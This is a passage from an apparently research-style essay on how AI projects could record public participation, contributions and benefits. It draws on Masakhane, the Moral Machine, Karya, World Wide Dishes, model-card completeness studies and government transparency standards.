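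The table describes both projects using fields from ParticipAIte, the atlas and the ledger. The entries come mainly from the projects' research papers and Kim and colleagues' coding, so other documents might fill some of the gaps.

| Format and field | Masakhane | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| ParticipAIte: stakeholder roles | Clients, collaborators, users, data creators | Data creators only |
| ParticipAIte: who initiated recruitment | No clear line between researchers and participants | Researchers |
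| ParticipAIte: route | Media and platforms, personal networks, events | Media and platforms |
| ParticipAIte: invitation | Blank | The game's website |
| Atlas: lifecycle stage | Problem formulation, data collection, training, evaluation | Misleading: nobody was building a particular car |
| Atlas: participants | Over 400 people from at least 20 countries | Website visitors who chose to play |
| Atlas: decisions influenced | Meeting agendas; which languages received benchmarks | None to cite for a particular system |
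| Atlas: mechanism | Votes on agendas; members chose their own benchmarks | None to cite; researchers analysed the answers |
| Ledger: contribution and date | A traceable submission for each benchmark | 39.61 million separate decisions |
| Ledger: contributor's role | Misleading if fixed, because roles changed | Player |
| Ledger: consent, retention, permitted uses | Blank | Would have to come from the website's terms |
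| Ledger: payment | Evaluators were volunteers; otherwise blank | None to cite |

The two projects differ most clearly in the atlas fields. Masakhane's members could decide what to work on, and the paper explains how. The Moral Machine's players expressed preferences that researchers could study, but no developer had agreed to act on them. The Moral Machine would probably fail the atlas's test for inclusion, which is right for a database about influence, though a database about public attitudes to AI would have good reason to include it.

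The participant numbers are the most misleading part. The 400 is a count of people and the 39.61 million is a count of decisions, which a reader skimming the table could miss. "Over 400" also covers very different amounts of work. According to Nekoto and colleagues, 33 participants contributed benchmarks and 11 evaluated translations. Those 11 assessed 707 translations within ten days, often with help from relatives and friends who are probably left out of any participant count.

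The backgrounds of Masakhane's participants are less certain than their number. Only 37 people answered a voluntary survey about education and occupation in February 2020, and the community grew by 30% in the next three months. A record based on this survey would describe fewer than a tenth of the participants.

The "data creators" role could also mislead readers into assuming that Masakhane's members produced most of the training data. Some members did translate their own stories and university theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant held sessions where Damara speakers recorded and translated phrases about their songs, clothing and prayers. But Masakhane's developers trained most of the benchmark models on an existing collection of religious texts, originally translated for missionary work.

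Kim and colleagues list both projects among the 17 that documented recruitment for every stakeholder group. This was much easier for the Moral Machine, because the only group it lists is the people who played. Pedestrians and passengers who might be affected by a car's choices are not listed separately, so nobody had to explain how the project recruited them. A project can therefore score as fully documented more easily if it defines its stakeholders narrowly.

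Even classifying recruitment routes takes judgement. Nekoto and colleagues report that recruitment for Masakhane started at a machine learning school, meetups and universities. Kim and colleagues did not list "organisations" for the project, although their category for organisations gives universities as an example. They presumably counted the school as an event, which is equally reasonable, but another coder might have ticked both categories.

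The ledger fields fit Masakhane surprisingly well for an informal community. Members submitted each benchmark through GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a history of proposed changes. Nekoto and colleagues chose GitHub partly so that others could contact contributors and contributors would feel ownership. Roles are harder to record because they change, so each entry should give the contributor's role at the time.

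The project also gives credit collectively. *Masakhane* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, lists its authors in random order after a symbol for the whole community. Software that looked for the first author would find the symbol, and the order of the other names does not indicate who did the most work.

A 2023 public-input exercise by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, falls somewhere between the two projects. The organisers asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model. Participants could propose principles online and vote on other people's. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models.

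Unlike the Moral Machine, this exercise has a decision to enter under "decisions influenced", but it has no obvious place on the four-level scale. Participants could write new principles, which resembles collaboration, while the organisers chose the method, the population and how to turn votes into training material, which is closer to consultation. The entry would need to give both facts and name the one principle that the company adopted. Otherwise "1,000 people helped write the model's principles" would suggest far more influence on the released product than the public record supports.

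### A common core with optional parts

Most of these difficulties come from describing a whole project in one entry. A separate entry for each group at each stage would be better. The housing project would have entries for tenants in March, tenants in September and the caseworkers. The workers' audit could have separate entries for its organisers and the people who supplied data, and the pavement map could have a new entry whenever participants gained more control. Masakhane's groups would be based on activities, such as evaluating translations, so one person could belong to several.

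Writing a separate entry for each group at each stage would produce more entries; five groups at six stages would make 30. Project teams should therefore write entries only for stages where a group took part or asked to take part, and list the remaining affected groups once. Databases would also need to count projects and entries separately, or a carefully described project would look like several.

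Each entry could have a small compulsory core:

1. the group, the stage and the dates;
2. what the group could change, and what somebody had already decided;
3. what the participants did;
4. whether they could propose new options, vote, block a decision or change the procedure;
5. what changed, what the project refused to change, and where a reader can check;
6. what the participants received.

The fourth field would replace the single level of empowerment with much narrower questions, such as "Could participants propose an option that wasn't on the organisers' list?" Two people reading the same minutes are more likely to agree on the answer to that than to "Was this collaboration?" Researchers could still work out the four levels from the answers, and people who prefer Arnstein's ladder or Fung's cube could use much of the same information.

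Optional modules could then cover matters that apply only to certain projects.

| Kind of participation | Extra fields |
|---|---|
| Workshops with invited groups | Recruitment routes, refusals and gaps, much as in ParticipAIte |
| Paid labelling | Rate of pay, rejected work, ways to question instructions |
| Surveys and online votes | Who wrote the questions, how people were selected, how the organisers combined answers |
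| Self-governing communities | Membership, voting rules, roles that people can move between |
| Systems with frequent updates | Tests and model versions, as in the ledger |

Projects may choose the modules that make them look good. A company might complete the workshop module in detail and ignore the one for paid labelling. Certain answers should therefore make a module compulsory. If a project reports paid annotators in the core, it would have to complete the labelling module or explain why it left it blank.

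The core also needs defined terms, with examples of borderline cases. For "vote", the guide might explain that a show of hands counts only if the organisers had agreed to follow the result. A project could still describe itself as "co-design" in a separate field that nobody uses for comparisons. The reasons for leaving a field empty should include "does not apply", which would have prevented the confusion in Kim and colleagues' "other" code.

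Free text is still necessary, because no list of options would have captured the exchange in Providence. A few sentences on how the discussion went could show that the official had intimidated people into agreement. But free text is poorly suited to facts that readers will want to count, and people tend to put everything awkward in a long box at the end of a form. Free text would work best beside each core field, with a short length limit.

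### How to test whether the terms work

The main question is whether people who independently read the same documents would describe a project in the same way. Existing studies can't answer it. Two members of Delgado and colleagues' team coded the 80 papers and discussed them until they agreed. Kim and colleagues' coders also discussed their material until they agreed. This is a reasonable way to explore new material, but it doesn't show how often the coders disagreed at first or whether a third person would have agreed with them.

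A proper test would use perhaps 50 projects of very different kinds, including crowdwork, community-led projects, public surveys and projects that participants stopped. Two or more coders who had not designed the schema would each fill in every field independently. The researchers would publish the coders' level of agreement on each field, measured before any discussion between them.

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two coders, corrects for this:

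κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose that two coders place 50 projects on the four-level scale and agree on 35, or 70%. Each coder uses "consult" for 60% of projects, "include" for 20%, and "collaborate" and "own" for 10% each. By chance they would agree 42% of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement of 70% would be fairly weak on a scale where most projects are "consult", because coders would often agree by chance. A weighted kappa could count a disagreement between "consult" and "own" as more serious than one between "consult" and "include".

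The test should compare the single four-level code with the narrower questions about proposing, voting, blocking and changing the procedure. If coders agreed on the questions but not on the level, databases should keep the questions and drop the level. If they disagreed on both, the cause could be vague documents or vague definitions. The researchers could investigate which by giving the coders fuller documents for some projects and seeing whether agreement improved.

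High agreement between coders would not prove that their entries were accurate. Two careful coders could both enter "over 400 participants" for Masakhane and mislead readers about how many people had built its benchmarks. The study should also ask people who took part in each project to fill in the core fields, and compare their answers with the coders'. Participants would notice a missing group or a vote whose result was ignored.

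## What would count as evidence of contributions and benefits

Clear terms make entries easier to compare, but readers also need a way to tell whether an entry is true. This is hard when a project makes several claims at once. Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, the annual report of an Indian nonprofit that pays people to produce language data, describes work with 20,000 low-income women on gender bias in six Indian languages. According to the report, the women "acted as co-designers and evaluators" and strengthened "community agency" by completing tasks on Karya's platform. The passage gives the number of women and the result of their work, a collection of more than 15,000 sentences. It doesn't name any design decision the women changed or explain how anyone measured their agency.

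A participation record should state separately whether people took part, contributed something, changed a decision and benefited from the project. For example, a tenant can attend a workshop and say nothing, give good advice that the department running the project ignores, or change the department's decision but never receive the report it promised.

| Claim | Housing example | Useful evidence | What an outsider can check |
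|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 14 tenants attended | Attendance lists, payment records | The total, if a steward or auditor sees the lists |
| Gave something | Tenants ranked 200 past requests | The ranking; dated workshop notes | The ranking, if the department publishes it |
| Changed a decision | Damp and mould became "urgent" | An earlier draft; minutes that give a reason | That the change came after the request, but rarely that the request caused it |
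| Gained something | £40 per workshop; a yearly report | Payment records; the report; recipients' confirmation | Whether the report exists; payments only through recipients or an auditor |

### Contributor roles and the work they miss

Academic publishers already have a standard list for describing contributions, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). Its 14 roles include "software", "data curation" and "writing – original draft". Readers learn more from these roles than from the order of authors' names. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 in one large database used CRediT. The taxonomy isn't meant to decide who counts as an author, so a paper could use it to describe what a tenant did without making the tenant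 an author.

The roles fit researchers much better than the people they involve, though. NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), the official text from a US standards organisation, lists patients under "resources", between "materials" and "laboratory samples", as something provided for a study. Hosseini and colleagues give recruiting participants as an example of "project administration", alongside monitoring budgets and organising logistics. The roles also suit papers better than other products. *Evolution and adoption of contributor role ontologies and taxonomies* argues that they can't capture all the contributions behind a dataset or software.

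CRediT's roles have not changed since 2015. Hosseini and colleagues, writing for the committee that manages CRediT, agree that it needs an update but report that the resources for one are currently unavailable. They also doubt that any single list could satisfy every discipline.

Such a list would miss the work of the "community ambassadors" for World Wide Dishes, the food dataset. In April 2024, volunteers described 765 dishes associated with 106 countries. The ambassadors, who came from the regions concerned, connected these volunteers with the organisers. *The Human Labour of Data Work* argues that the ambassadors made the dataset possible by building trust, making it easier to take part and explaining local customs.

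Some of that trust existed long before the project. One ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years, and hoped this had reassured people that nobody would take advantage of them. Another kept posting on social media but got fewer contributions than expected, and then contacted people individually.

The ambassadors also noticed obstacles that the organisers had missed. Contributors could read the consent form in their own languages but could not understand it, so the organisers wrote a shorter version and explained terms such as "cookies". Ambassadors asked for a website that would work on slow 2G connections. An ambassador filled in the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online.

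Local knowledge affected what went into the dataset. One ambassador realised that it had too few dishes from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. Another timed appeals for contributions to coincide with Ramadan, when families prepare special dishes.

Under CRediT, much of this work would probably be recorded as "project administration", and the six years of classes would not appear at all. A count of submissions would also miss this work. The project's leaderboard credited the Philippines with 33 dishes from one contributor and Cameroon with 52 dishes from 17 contributors. Some contributors had asked their mothers and grandmothers for details, so the leaderboard undercounted the people who supplied knowledge.

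Ten of the study's eleven authors had been organisers and ambassadors, so the evidence that ambassadors were essential comes mostly from people who had held that role. The study also didn't compare regions with and without ambassadors. But some of the ambassadors' contributions are specific enough to check. For example, anyone with both versions of the consent form could see what changed.

Communities can write their own lists of contributions. *Which contributions count?* (2021) examined thousands of open-source software projects that use the All Contributors scheme and compared their lists with the statistics that code-sharing platforms produce by default. The communities' lists made work other than coding more visible, but they could miss several contributors. A participation record should therefore use logs to show who submitted something and participants' accounts to show who else helped.

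In January 2025, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research launched the NIHR Public Contributor Roles Framework, a list designed for members of the public. It brings together the ways patients, carers and communities can take part in the institute's work. An AI version could add "mediator" as a role. This would fit with what *The Human Labour of Data Work* recommends, which is that projects create formal posts for mediators.

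Some researchers interviewed for *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms Among Cohort Holders* pointed out that people can claim CRediT roles by ticking boxes, without anyone checking. A more useful entry would describe the task, estimate the hours and name somebody who saw the work. For the tenant who reassured neighbours and interpreted at the housing workshop, it might read: "Mediator: visited neighbours on two evenings and interpreted at one workshop; about seven hours; confirmed by the association."

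Recording the hours staff spend organising public involvement matters because budgets often leave this work out. NIHR ARC South London, a health research collaboration, has called for better costing of this work and for support with the emotional strain on staff of being "stuck in the middle". A project that records seven unpaid hours can include them in its next budget.

### Showing that participants changed a decision

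Tenants asked the housing department in March to treat damp and mould as urgent, and the department did so on 9 April. If the department's log links the request to the change, that link records the department's own explanation of its decision. Mushkani claims no more than this for the links in the ledger.

The explanation could be wrong even if every date is right. Managers might have planned the change in February, or a new safety rule might have required it. The department could also have made the change for its own reasons and then looked for a comment to match. If a workshop produces 50 comments, most changes the department already wants to make will probably resemble one of them. A repeatable test, like those in the ledger, would show that the model now treats damp as urgent, but it would not show why the model was changed.

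Other evidence can make the department's explanation more or less believable:

- a dated plan from before the workshop that lists damp as "routine";
- minutes in which managers give the tenants' request as their reason;
- the absence of another likely cause, such as a new law;
- signs that the department had resisted the change or had to pay for it.

The dated plan probably gives the most useful evidence for the effort. Before inviting anyone, the department would publish a page listing the decisions it expected to make. If the final decision matched the plan, the department would struggle to present it as the tenants' idea. Tenants may also persuade a department to keep something it was about to drop. The plan would not show that influence, so the minutes would have to record it.

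Public bodies sometimes publish "you said, we did" tables after a consultation. If they list only the requests they accepted, almost any consultation will look successful. The table is much more informative if it also includes rejected requests and unkept promises.

| Tenants said | The department did | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat damp and mould as urgent | Accepted and changed the category | Tenants' request | February plan; minutes of 9 April |
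| Let us appeal against the model's decisions | Rejected | Cost | No estimate published |
| Tell us each year how long repairs take | Accepted, but has sent no report | None | The association has received nothing 14 months after launch |

Readers can now see that the department accepted two of three requests and carried out one. They can also ask how much an appeals process would have cost. The table doesn't prove that tenants caused the change to the damp category, but tenants can check it against their own notes and add any request the department left out.

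Simple totals are less useful. Partnership on AI's *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, a workbook for organisations that test AI systems for unfairness, suggests counting the changes that teams make in response to feedback. Moving a button and abandoning a model would each count as one change, and a team could raise its total by splitting one change into five. Another of the workbook's measures is harder to inflate. It checks whether what an organisation did with people's data when the project ended matched what it told them when they consented.

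### Gains that outlast a system

Benefits are hard to record because planned ones may end early and others may be unplanned. For example, three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed had built algorithms that nonprofits no longer used.

One collaboration broke down just before the nonprofit was due to start using the algorithm, even though its chief executive had been very enthusiastic at first. The researcher thought bringing the nonprofit into many more meetings, including technical ones, might have helped.

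If a record showed only whether the system was in use, these projects would look like failures. But partners can benefit in other ways. One interviewee mentioned funding, new data collection practices, legitimacy with governments and AI literacy. One nonprofit centre chose not to use an algorithm in its daily work but still benefited because the research helped with important administrative tasks.

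Kim and colleagues did not interview the partners, and researchers have an obvious reason to remember an abandoned system as worthwhile in other ways. A record should therefore include evidence suited to each claimed benefit. A grant letter would confirm funding, and a form that staff still use would confirm a change in data collection. Legitimacy is vaguer, but an official's invitation to join a committee would be some evidence of it. For AI literacy, staff could describe something they can do now that they couldn't before.

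The record should also list what the project team gained. One interviewee valued long partnerships partly because they could produce several research papers instead of a single application. If the partner received an algorithm it used for six months and the researchers published four papers, the record should show both.

### Three projects' terms in numbers

Published terms for pay or sharing benefits range from an hourly rate to an explicit statement that nobody was paid. Karya pays about $5 an hour, up to 20 times the local minimum wage, according to NDTV. The Karya Institute, its research arm, has set out a pay scale that rises with skill to $25 an hour.

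A good hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean large earnings. By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That is an average of at most about $22 each, or less than four and a half hours' pay at $5 an hour. Many of these people may have signed up without doing any work, in which case the rest earned more. The seven workers whom Karya profiles had earned between $333 and $2,762, at least 15 times the average, so their earnings are a poor guide to what a new worker should expect.

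Karya also reports raising workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, using a baseline that workers reported in a survey. Its entry on MIT Solve, a site for social enterprises, gives the same percentage as a rise in *household* income. The difference matters because 72% of workers had no income of their own before Karya, so a percentage increase in their individual income can't be calculated. A record should state whose income rose, from what amount and over what period.

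Karya promises workers royalties as well as wages. According to a TIME article quoted by The Living Library, workers receive the proceeds whenever somebody resells data they created. Karya's impact page gives a total for wages but none for royalties, and Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion piece, describes the payments as "thin". Some of the data is unlikely to earn royalties at all. For example, about 48,000 people worked on Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects, but it is now open source, so companies have little reason to buy it.

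*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a South African project that made ten hours of recordings with eight speakers of isiXhosa. Researchers can use the recordings for free. Companies need a commercial licence, which is free for African companies. The contract requires any licence fees to go towards new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages, so the eight speakers would receive more money only if they were hired again, though other speakers might get paid work. Rajab and colleagues report paying the speakers "a fair rate" but don't give the amount.

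Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Monthly fees would start at 1% of the original production cost and grow by 20% each quarter. Taken literally, those fees would total about 16% of the original cost after a year, enough to produce fewer than two more hours at the same cost per hour. They do not explain the difference. In a participation record, this growth belongs under "promised" until someone reports actual licence income.

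World Wide Dishes paid its contributors nothing because it lacked funding, and it recruited them openly as volunteers. It thanked them by name if they agreed, and added two especially committed ambassadors to the organising team. Some ambassadors were selective about whom they approached, because they were asking friends and relatives to work for free.

| | Karya | Esethu speech dataset | World Wide Dishes |
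|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 200,000 signed up | 8 speakers | More than 170 contributors and ambassadors |
| Pay | About $5 an hour | "A fair rate", amount not given | None |
| Later benefits promised | Royalties for workers | Licence fees for new datasets | Public thanks |
| Benefits reported so far | $4.42 million in wages; no total for royalties | Pay for speakers; no licence income reported | Names in the acknowledgements; authorship for some ambassadors |

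World Wide Dishes offered the least money, but its terms are easy to check because it promised little. The other two lack the figures that would show whether later benefits arrived.

### An example of a benefit entry

A benefit entry needs to identify who receives the benefit, what kind it is, what the project promised and what it delivered. It also needs the date of the latest check, somebody who can confirm the answer, and a date for checking again. This is how the housing department's entries might look 14 months after launch:

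| Recipient | Kind | Promised | Delivered | Last checked | Who confirms | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tenants | Pay | £40 per workshop | Paid in full | One month after the last workshop | Tenants, through their association | Not needed |
| Tenants' association | Information | Yearly report on waiting times | Nothing | 14 months after launch | The association | 18 months after launch |
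| Tenants with damp or mould | Better service | Faster repairs | Unknown | 14 months after launch | An auditor, from repair records | 18 months after launch |
| Housing department | Data | 200 ranked requests for testing the model | Received | September workshop | The department | When it next reuses the ranking |

Tenants with damp or mould are probably the largest group who could benefit, and most of them never attended a workshop. The missing report would have helped show whether their repairs became faster. Changing a category to "urgent" is evidence of influence, but tenants benefit only if someone does the repair.

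Without a follow-up date, an entry keeps the answer from its last update, so an abandoned algorithm could stay listed as a working tool. The atlas's missing end dates cause a similar problem. Some benefits also arrive late, so an early check could miss a grant that a partner wins the following year.

A single check at the end of the project would be too early. A sensible default would be to check again a year later, and whenever the main researcher leaves or the partner changes how it collects data, since those events ended several of the systems described in the Michigan interviews. If nobody answers by the due date, the database should automatically mark the entry "not confirmed since" the date of the last check, so that readers know the information is old even if the project team has disbanded.

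### Whether to require participants' own assessments

Participants are the best source on whether the £40 arrived, whether the record describes their request accurately and whether they would take part again. They are less likely to know why managers changed the damp category, so their belief that they caused the change is weak evidence that they did.

Health research shows the problem with relying on such assessments. *Measuring impacts of patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE)* (Lammons, Buffardi and Marks, 2025) examined 27 reviews of public involvement and found that studies often reported nothing about its effects. Studies that did report effects relied mainly on asking researchers and members of the public afterwards what they thought had changed. Few checked the answers against other sources or followed people over time. The reported effects were both good and bad, so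 these assessments can be critical.

People may also hesitate to criticise an organisation they depend on, as when a tenant is waiting for the housing department to make a repair or a data worker is hoping for another task. The association should therefore collect the answers and pass on only totals, or comments that people have agreed to share. With only three caseworkers, even a total could reveal someone's answer, so their union might report only whether anyone disputed the record.

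Low response rates can make the results look better than they are. Suppose five of the 14 tenants answer and all five say taking part was worthwhile. The department could advertise 100% satisfaction, but the true figure for all 14 could be anywhere from 36% to 100%.

Projects should have to ask participants for assessments, but participants should be free not to answer. The record would state how many people the association asked, how many answered and what they said. Three questions would be enough: whether they received what the project had promised, whether the account of their contribution is accurate, and whether they would take part again on the same terms. The project should pay for the time this takes and ask again at the follow-up date. If a tenant reports never receiving £40 and the department's accounts show a payment, the record should include both statements until somebody finds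 out what happened.

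## Whether records would be completed and change how projects behave

Few projects set aside time to ask participants to check an entry and to confirm a year later what those participants received. The history of similar standards suggests that many teams wouldn't do this unprompted. Developers tend to complete the parts of a form that are easy or useful to them and skip the parts about limits and people. Teams publish a form far more often when it is compulsory, but publication doesn't show that anyone treated participants better.

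### How fully developers complete model cards and datasheets

Researchers have studied model cards on an unusually large scale because Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, shows a model's card on its page if the developer has written one. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

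Most of the cards had large gaps, though. The table shows how many included each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| How to cite the model | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Among the model cards for the most popular models, far more explained how to cite the model than described its limitations. Many of these models came from academic research, where citations help the developer's career.

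Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from software that builds a model and writes part of its card. Somebody would have to write most of a participation record by hand, because software can estimate a model's carbon emissions but can't check whether a tenants' association received its yearly report.

More recent figures are no more encouraging. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to extract the documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. About 39% named their datasets, 17% described limitations and 10% covered safety risks. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, but the two studies selected models and searched their documentation differently, so the similarity isn't good evidence that nothing has changed. Nearly every record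 had something in its description field, but few of the descriptions had much substance.

Dataset documentation is weak where participation would appear. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets and found that creators were best at explaining how to use the data and very poor at documenting how it was created and would be maintained. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete documentation (a correlation of −0.38). It suggests this is because coordination is harder and nobody is in overall charge. Participation may therefore be especially poorly documented in the datasets that relied on the most people.

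### Disclosure can also decline

Developers who disclose something one year may stop the next. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclosed their training data received more than 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores large AI companies on 100 indicators, reports a similar decline in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in many of the indicators and the addition of new companies. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

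The 2024 edition is more hopeful. In 2023 the researchers relied on information companies had already published. In 2024 they asked each company to submit a report, then discussed the gaps with its staff. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, including whether they used human labour to create training data. People may answer awkward questions if someone asks them directly and publishes the result.

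This pressure is weaker on companies that are already doing well enough. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. A ranking of participation records would probably have the same effect.

### Health research has more frameworks than users

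Health researchers have had the GRIPP2 checklist since 2017, but many seem to ignore it. *Patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE) in Otolaryngology research*, a review of ear, nose and throat trials, found ten studies that reported involving patients or the public, none of which mentioned GRIPP2. Nine described the involvement in their methods sections, but the studies did not address the checklist's items on critical reflection and the influence of involvement. This is a small sample from one specialty, but the review cites similar findings elsewhere, and Hammoud, Alsabek and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review on the frequency and quality of reporting*, also describe the reporting of public involvement as poor.

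The gaps are in the parts that a participation record most needs. A project team would find it much harder to admit that a patient panel changed nothing than to write that the panel met twice.

Nunn and colleagues noted that most existing frameworks are used only by the people who made them, so publishing another would not necessarily help. The review *Frameworks to Evaluate the Quality of Public Involvement* found six frameworks just for judging the quality of involvement, all developed in universities.

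STARDIT, ParticipAIte and the Participation Ledger likewise show little recent sign of use by other teams. A new format from another research group would probably need a funder or public body to adopt it before many people filled it in.

### Many companies would have little to record

Even a company that completed every field honestly might have little participation to describe. Kallina and colleagues asked 130 AI practitioners about a system they had worked on. The table compares the people affected by these systems with the people the teams involved.

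| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected them | Practitioners who said their team involved them |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group they expected their system to affect. They found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public.

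Teams usually involved outsiders late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). None of the ten practitioners interviewed had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people, and nearly all said that managers or a client had set it. A participation record for such a project would show that the company had settled the objective, the most important question, before inviting anyone to take part.

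Three quarters of the participants in Kallina and colleagues' survey came from the online platform Prolific, and most were men in the UK. The researchers mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, so people who care about it are probably overrepresented, and actual practice in the industry could be worse than they found.

Guidance and practice differ widely because they have different aims. The guidance documents that Kallina and colleagues read recommend participation mainly to give affected communities more influence. Only 11% of practitioners gave a similar reason for involving people, whereas 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, usually to make a product that customers would buy. More guidance would not remove that difference, but a compulsory record might make it harder to present customer research as public participation.

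### Why people leave fields blank

Writing a good record takes time. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research took an average of 40 minutes to write each detailed model card. A participation record would take longer because different people hold the facts. For the housing project, the writer would have to find the minutes, ask the finance team about the £40 payments and wait for the tenants' association to reply. The project's budget might have run out by the time the yearly report was due.

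Completing records also brings little reward. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research finding that AI documentation often lacks a clear purpose or organisational incentives. Researchers can list a paper on a CV, but they get no credit for reporting more than a year later that a partner has stopped using the system. Giving each record named authors and a permanent identifier would slightly increase the incentive for academics, but probably not for busy council officers.

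Legal risk affects what people write as well as whether they write. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the sections on limitations included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model for medical diagnosis, compared with 12% across all cards. Disclaimers can help users, but they also protect developers. The housing department's lawyers might be happy to publish a list of payments but not a list of broken promises that tenants could use in a complaint.

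Developers may also leave things out of a record for fear of looking bad. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Someone under that pressure is unlikely to write a frank entry about rejected requests.

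A funder could reduce this fear by promising not to penalise projects for failures they report, while penalising failures it discovers itself. Without that promise, projects are usually safest writing vague entries.

### Journals, funders, buyers and the law

Each body that might require a participation record has a different way to enforce the rule.

| Who requires the record | What they can withhold | What they would miss |
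|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Publication | Projects without a paper; events after publication |
| Funders | Grant payments | Companies that fund their own work |
| Public buyers | Budgets or contracts | Systems that public bodies don't buy |
| Governments, by law | Permission to operate; money, through fines | Whatever the law exempts or regulators don't check |

Journals and conferences could quickly start requiring participation records, because they already decide what authors must submit. But most of the companies in Kallina and colleagues' survey would have no reason to submit a paper.

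Funders can influence a project before it recruits anyone. Johnson, Gill and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Scope, Intent and Extent of Published Conceptual Frameworks* that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research expects the work it supports to include public involvement. A funder of AI projects could go further by withholding a small final payment until participants had confirmed what they received. Part of that payment should be reserved for the community organisation so that it doesn't lose money because of the project team's failure.

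The clearest evidence that a requirement increases publication comes from the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in November 2021. Hess-Rheingans and colleagues report that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, after the standard became compulsory for central government. About six had appeared in the first two and a half years. By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

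The requirement probably caused much of this increase, although departments were also using more AI and a central team was helping them write records. The growth also included ten records from local government and the devolved administrations, published in the months before May 2025. One, from Camden Council in London, describes a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent.

These numbers don't give a compliance rate, because people outside government can't easily tell how many records are missing. The government met its target of publishing a record for every tool that departments had identified by March 2025, but the departments identified the tools themselves. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single compulsory system counts every AI tool in use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

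The standard is government policy, not law. Murray explained that before a team receives money for a tool covered by the standard, it must commit to publishing a record. Funding can be withheld from a team that refuses, but the team only has to promise a record at that point. A similar rule for participation records would work better with a second check after launch, because most benefits and broken promises come after funding is approved.

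Murray cited the same standard in answer to a question about transparency when departments buy AI from private companies. Public buyers could add participation to such a requirement, or use a contract clause like the one Mushkani drafted for the ledger.

Requiring a document doesn't make it useful. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reported that many departments and agencies had not made their statements easy to find or informative.

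Kallina and colleagues think law could be an effective way to influence companies because they pay attention to compliance. Meeting legal requirements was a motive for only 28% of the practitioners they surveyed, but those who chose it ranked it as their second most important. Kallina and colleagues suggest a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, in which a company would explain how it agreed the system's objective with affected communities. This would record participation while people could still change the objective.

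Evidence from the EU is weaker. Companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others on the 2025 transparency index, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But signing was voluntary, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Kallina and colleagues cite research showing that technology companies treated the EU's data protection law mainly as a commercial and legal risk. Companies might treat a participation law the same way and produce records that satisfy lawyers but are of little use to tenants.

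For public projects, requirements from funders and buyers look like the best place to start. Funders and buyers can require the form for a few projects first and change it if it doesn't work, which is much harder with a law. Getting companies that sell only to private customers to complete records would still take a legal requirement or customer pressure.

### Box-ticking and the visible blank

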